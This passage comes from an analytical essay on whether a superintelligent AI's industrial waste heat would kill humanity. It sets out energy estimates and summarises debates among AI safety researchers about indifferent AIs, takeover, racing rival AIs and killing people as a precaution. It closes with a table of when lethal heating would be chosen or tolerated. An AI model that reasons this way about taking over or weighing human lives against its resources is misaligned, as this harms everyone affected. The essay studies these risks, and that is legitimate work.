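Computing would also grow less than the heat budget, because engines and heat pumps use up much of the gain. With a 900 K heat source, raising the radiators from 350 K to their best temperature adds nearly four doublings to the heat budget but only about one and a half to computing.

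The oceans are a further problem for the argument, because they can store so much heat that a fast-growing AI could pass the steady limit long before the planet had time to warm. An industry that doubled every month would release about 1.4 × 10²⁵ joules by the time it reached 3.6 × 10¹⁸ watts. That heat, spread through the full depth of the oceans, would warm them by only 2.5 °C. If the AI then moved its growth into space and shut down most of its reactors, it would never have needed a hot surface.

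Whether people could survive this would depend on where the heat went. If the AI heated only the top hundred metres of the sea, the same energy would bring that layer to boiling point. Mixing the heat evenly would take huge pumps, and an AI indifferent to people would install them only if they helped its machines. The oceans therefore make lasting heat less useful, but don't rule out a short, lethal burst like the one in the story.

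A few months would matter most to an AI that valued early computing very highly or had a rival to outgrow. The outcome of a conflict depends on how much industry each side has at the same moment. An advantage of 4.4 doublings means 21 times as much industry, whether it took four years or four days to build. But rivals on the same planet would share its limit on heat, so an AI that held back would leave room for the other's reactors. AIs able to boil the oceans might be much better than people at making agreements that hold, and could settle the conflict before either reached the limit.

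## Whether an indifferent AI would accept lethal heat

The argument from heat often conflates the claim that an AI would seek a hot surface because heat would serve its goal with the claim that it would keep heating the planet past the point where people die. An AI could kill people with waste heat even if a cooler planet would suit it better, just as a factory owner can warm a river without wanting warm water.

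### Seeking heat and tolerating it

An AI would seek heat only if all six premises held, including the doubtful ones about the atmosphere and space. It would tolerate heat as long as its industry on Earth was large enough to warm the surface, limiting that industry had some disadvantage, and it did not care about the people harmed. The claim about tolerance is much easier to defend, because heat kills people at far lower temperatures than it disables machines.

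| Temperature | Applies to | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 288 K (15 °C) | Average surface | Present climate |
| 295 K (22 °C) | Average surface | The first regions pass the theoretical limit for survival outdoors |
| 300 K (27 °C) | Average surface | Most places where people now live pass it |
| 325 K (52 °C) | Average surface | A wet Earth's outgoing infrared reaches its ceiling |
| 360 to 430 K (87 to 160 °C) | Silicon chips | From the H100's rated temperature to the highest estimated optimum |
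| 450 to 820 K (177 to 547 °C) | Radiators | Best temperatures for computing, depending on the reactor |
| 773 K (500 °C) | Silicon carbide chips | Small circuits last more than a year |

Computers could run with little difficulty on a planet at 300 K (27 °C), because data centres that take in coolant at 45 °C could still shed heat to the outside air over much of its surface.

An AI that limited machine heat to 2 watts per square metre, to keep the climate close to today's, would give up 95% of the power it could use on a wet Earth. Its equipment could run without difficulty at temperatures well above today's.

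The AI might prefer a cool surface to a hot one, because radiators above the water vapour would work better. It would still let the planet warm if shading it, or moving industry elsewhere, took more resources than the greater efficiency would save. If it did cool the planet, it would have no reason to stop at 15 °C.

### What follows from strict indifference

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* deals only with an AI that gives people no weight at all, a limit he clarified in a note at the top after commenters took the post for a wider claim. He argues that such an AI would not leave Earth alone just because the rest of the universe holds far more energy, since it can take both. The biosphere only has to yield more energy than it takes to collect. He says, from memory and without rechecking, that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times as much energy as the AI could collect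 there from sunlight in a day.

That is about right for land. Living things hold some 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of it would release about 2 × 10²² joules. An industry running at the maximum power a wet Earth allows would use that much in less than two weeks. The freedom to warm the planet is worth more to the AI than the biosphere is as fuel, because it multiplies the power available on Earth by about twenty for as long as the industry runs.

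Soares gives two further reasons, unrelated to heat, to expect an indifferent AI to kill people. An AI that enclosed the Sun in collectors would leave Earth to freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill them than to monitor them well enough to prevent this. If he is right about that, people might die before the planet warmed at all.

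Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) argues against the belief that superintelligences will ignore Earth because the solar system is large. An AI that left a gap in a shell of solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would give up a fraction of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of French billionaire Bernard Arnault's wealth, about $170 billion, is $77, and he does not send that amount to everyone who would like it. He has no reason to give away even such a small sum unless he wants what the money would achieve.

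Commenters pointed out that Arnault does give to charity. One put the total at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Yudkowsky had already limited his claim to goals that Arnault does not share, so the objection does not refute his argument. It does show that a very rich agent would need little goodwill to give up such a small part of its wealth, a point that Soares and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had debated earlier.

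### The price of keeping Earth livable

Christiano replied to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the probability nearer 50% than 99%. He asked Soares to put numbers on the argument, and guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought people were much more likely to die from a climate wrecked by fast industrial growth than from a shell built around the Sun. He estimated that keeping Earth fit for people would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year", or by only hours or days if growth were as fast as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

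A rough calculation supports the size of his guess. A probe that left now at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are about 16.5 billion light years away today. Each year of delay brings that boundary in by roughly one light year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so a year costs

3 × 1 / (1.65 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

of everything in reach. A month costs about one part in 66 billion. Even the longest saving estimated earlier for a hot Earth, 11.8 years with a doubling time of one year, is worth only about two parts in a billion.

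Yudkowsky's figure for the sunlight, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, also lies within Christiano's range. They broadly agree on how few resources a superintelligence would give up by sparing people, but disagree about whether it would care enough to do so.

Christiano thought it hard to be confident that an AI wouldn't give up a tiny share of its resources to spare humanity. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on gods whom many people doubt, and on many other aims. Training produces messy preferences, and an AI could easily pick up some small concern, for or against, about the civilisation that made it. Because sparing humanity would take so little, that concern would matter more than the resources. He listed three more likely reasons for mass death than pure indifference: war between AIs, a weak AI that had to kill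 to take over, and an AI with unusual preferences, such as impatience or a wish to turn Earth in particular into a data centre.

Soares answered that he hadn't thought deeply about the question, because he cared mainly about who would control the universe's resources. He did not expect long wars over resources, since he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he thought such an AI might replace people with an improved copy, which he counts as killing everyone. He compared this to humans who set out to preserve nature but might redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals.

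Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, agreed with Christiano and, in the same discussion, addressed the worry about rival superintelligences. He estimated that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with keeping that person alive. This weakens the case for killing people as a precaution once the AI is secure. But a strictly indifferent AI would still choose whichever option used fewer resources, and killing people would remove the need for guards.

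### What slight concern would buy

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with Soares that industrial growth would probably kill everyone if AIs held all the power and had no motive to keep people alive. But he estimated that keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month, and that an AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He put the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to accept this loss at 85%, and the chance that a small motive would fail to save people at 20%. Together, these estimates give about a 70% chance that AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough to save people.

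He also distinguishes saving people from saving the planet. An AI with very slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. It might instead scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources.

A person in a shelter needs about 100 watts of food. If crops under artificial light turn 1% of the electricity into food, feeding that person takes 10 kilowatts, and heat pumps might need another 5 to keep the shelter cool on a planet near boiling. Sheltering eight billion people would therefore take 1.2 × 10¹⁴ watts, which is about six times humanity's present energy use but only 0.6% of the heat a wet Earth can shed. An industry that doubled every month would make up that 0.6% in about six hours. Building the shelters and moving people into them would take longer, though Greenblatt estimates probably less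 than a month. He allows up to three years, and probably less than one, for leaving Earth intact and growing in space instead.

Slight concern for people therefore wouldn't reliably lead an AI to keep the planet cool. The AI could protect people and give up less by heating the surface and sheltering them. It would need to care about Earth itself, or about people's wish to live on it, to choose the slower course of keeping the surface cool.

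A commenter on Greenblatt's notes disputed the inference that an AI that cares slightly about something would give it a small share of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. If about 20 billion galaxies are in reach, a month's delay loses roughly a third of a galaxy, and an AI that compared Earth directly with that loss might well choose to avoid the delay. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a small part of vast resources, whatever else that part could be used for. He added that even people with fairly utilitarian views, who judge actions by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy.

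The commenter is right that the conclusion depends on the form of the preference. An AI that added up value across the universe, with no limit and no special regard for what already exists, would treat people almost as an indifferent one would. Humans show that other kinds of preference are possible. Nobody knows which kind a superintelligence would have, and Greenblatt's percentages are informed guesses. In later comments he put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at about 35%, and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%.

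Greenblatt lists three cases in which an AI's slight concern for humans would not protect them. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it far more than a millionth of what it values. It might never act on such a small priority, as often happens in large organisations. Or it might be racing other AIs.

### What people could offer in return

People might also try to pay for a cool planet through trade, but gains from trade don't guarantee that the weaker side survives. David Ricardo showed that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example of two countries that make hot dogs and buns, trading saves the more productive country one hour of labour and the other five. That calculation assumes the weaker country's workers continue to exist. Cars replaced working horses because the horses' work no longer covered the cost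 of their hay.

To hold machine heat to 2 watts per square metre instead of 42, the AI would have to give up about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 2.5 megawatts for every person alive. That is 25,000 times the power a person's body uses, and it is hard to think of any work a person could do for a superintelligence that would be worth that much. Sheltering people would take only 15 kilowatts each, which their work would be more likely to justify.

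Another commenter replied to Yudkowsky that people fight back when attacked, and that other AIs may come to distrust an agent that preys on its neighbours. The commenter also thought the raw material in human bodies was worth far too little to justify an attack. That point holds for an AI that wants atoms, but heating the planet would free far more resources than human bodies contain. The prospect of a fight would matter most to the AI while people could still damage its industry, so any bargain over the climate would have to come early, and people would need some way to enforce it after they had become weak.

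Some outsiders might also reward the AI for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt gives considerable weight to such trade, either with aliens or with distant agents that the AI could predict but never contact. Soares doubts that these outsiders would want people left as they are. If they accepted stored brain scans instead, the trade would give the AI no reason to keep the surface cool.

### A race between AIs

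If a lone AI plans to settle the universe, a month's delay loses it one part in 66 billion of the resources it could eventually reach. If it has a rival and both their industries double every month, the same delay leaves its industry half the size of the rival's. Christiano called this kind of competition the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He reasoned that moving a few days faster gains the AIs almost nothing as a group, but can decide which of them gets most of the resources.

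Even an AI that cared slightly about people might keep building reactors, because its rivals share the planet's limit on heat. If it held back, it would lose the contest to them and the planet would warm anyway. Greenblatt similarly argues that even if some AIs don't want to expand, expansion will happen as long as some others do, unless someone coordinates or fights to stop it.

If the AIs agreed on a limit and none of them cared about people, they would set it at whatever level suited their machines. On a wet Earth that could be just below the runaway greenhouse threshold, with the surface near 325 K, and almost everyone outdoors would die before it got that hot. The agreement would protect people only if some party valued them enough to insist on a lower limit and was powerful enough to sway the others.

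### Whether people would live long enough to die of heat

Machine heat would make most inhabited places lethal if energy use reached about 600 times today's level, which would take a little over nine doublings. An AI that controlled that much industry would no longer need human workers, and could probably have killed everyone already if it had wanted to. People would still be alive only if killing them had never been worth the effort, or if the AI had a reason to keep them alive.

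The oceans would slow the warming. Heating their top hundred metres by 12 °C takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ joules. An industry that doubled every month would not have released that much heat until it reached about 23,000 times present energy use, some five months after it passed 600 times. Land would heat sooner, especially around the machines. If the industry ran on sunlight, people would probably starve first, because the solar panels would leave nowhere to grow food.

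John Clark Levin argued in 2026 that people are unlikely to die passively as industry expands around them, and would fight desperately if the oceans were boiling. Either they would defeat the AI before it was strong enough to win, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Heat could kill billions who were no longer resisting only if the AI took away their power almost at once, without killing them, and then cared too little to prevent their deaths. Levin therefore expects a superintelligence to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He puts the chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of humanity at only 8%.

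His argument is strongest for an AI that people could still hurt. A much stronger AI could disable people's weapons and computers and then ignore them, so it could leave them alive at first without any special mildness. Levin also observes that electronics could survive a far wider range of altered climates than people could, which supports the claim about tolerance regardless of what killed most people first.

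The takeover itself might kill many people. In the cases where industrial growth does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, and more if the AI is weak and has to make sure it wins. Overall, he estimates that if AIs acting against their makers' intentions take over, about half of all people would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. Those figures include deaths from heat and other industrial damage, but he gives no separate estimate for heat.

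### When an AI would choose, tolerate or avoid lethal heat

The outcomes below concern people who are still alive when the AI's industry becomes large enough to warm the planet.

| Condition | Lethal heating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly indifferent AI, oceans covered or removed, slow growth in space | Chosen | Hotter ground sheds much more heat, and the AI has nowhere better to build |
| Strictly indifferent AI, oceans in place, slow growth in space | Tolerated | Holding back would cost 95% of its power on Earth |
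| Strictly indifferent AI, growth in space as fast as on Earth | Possibly avoided | Heat saves no time, though the AI may later block the sunlight or dismantle the planet |
| Strictly indifferent AI that relies on ground-based solar power | Mostly avoided | The panels add little heat, but they take the farmland |
| Slight concern for people, patient AI, no rivals | Tolerated outdoors, with people in shelters | Shelters cost less than a cool planet |
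| Concern for Earth, or for people's wish to live on it | Avoided | The delay costs about a billionth of the AI's eventual resources or less |
| Slight concern, very impatient AI | Tolerated | Even a month matters too much |
| People hold something that the AI needs | Avoided while they hold it | The AI loses more by breaking the bargain than by waiting |
| Race between AIs without an agreement | Tolerated, even by AIs with slight concern | Restraint hands the advantage to a rival |
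| Race between AIs with an agreed limit on heat | Tolerated unless a strong party objects | The limit protects the machines |
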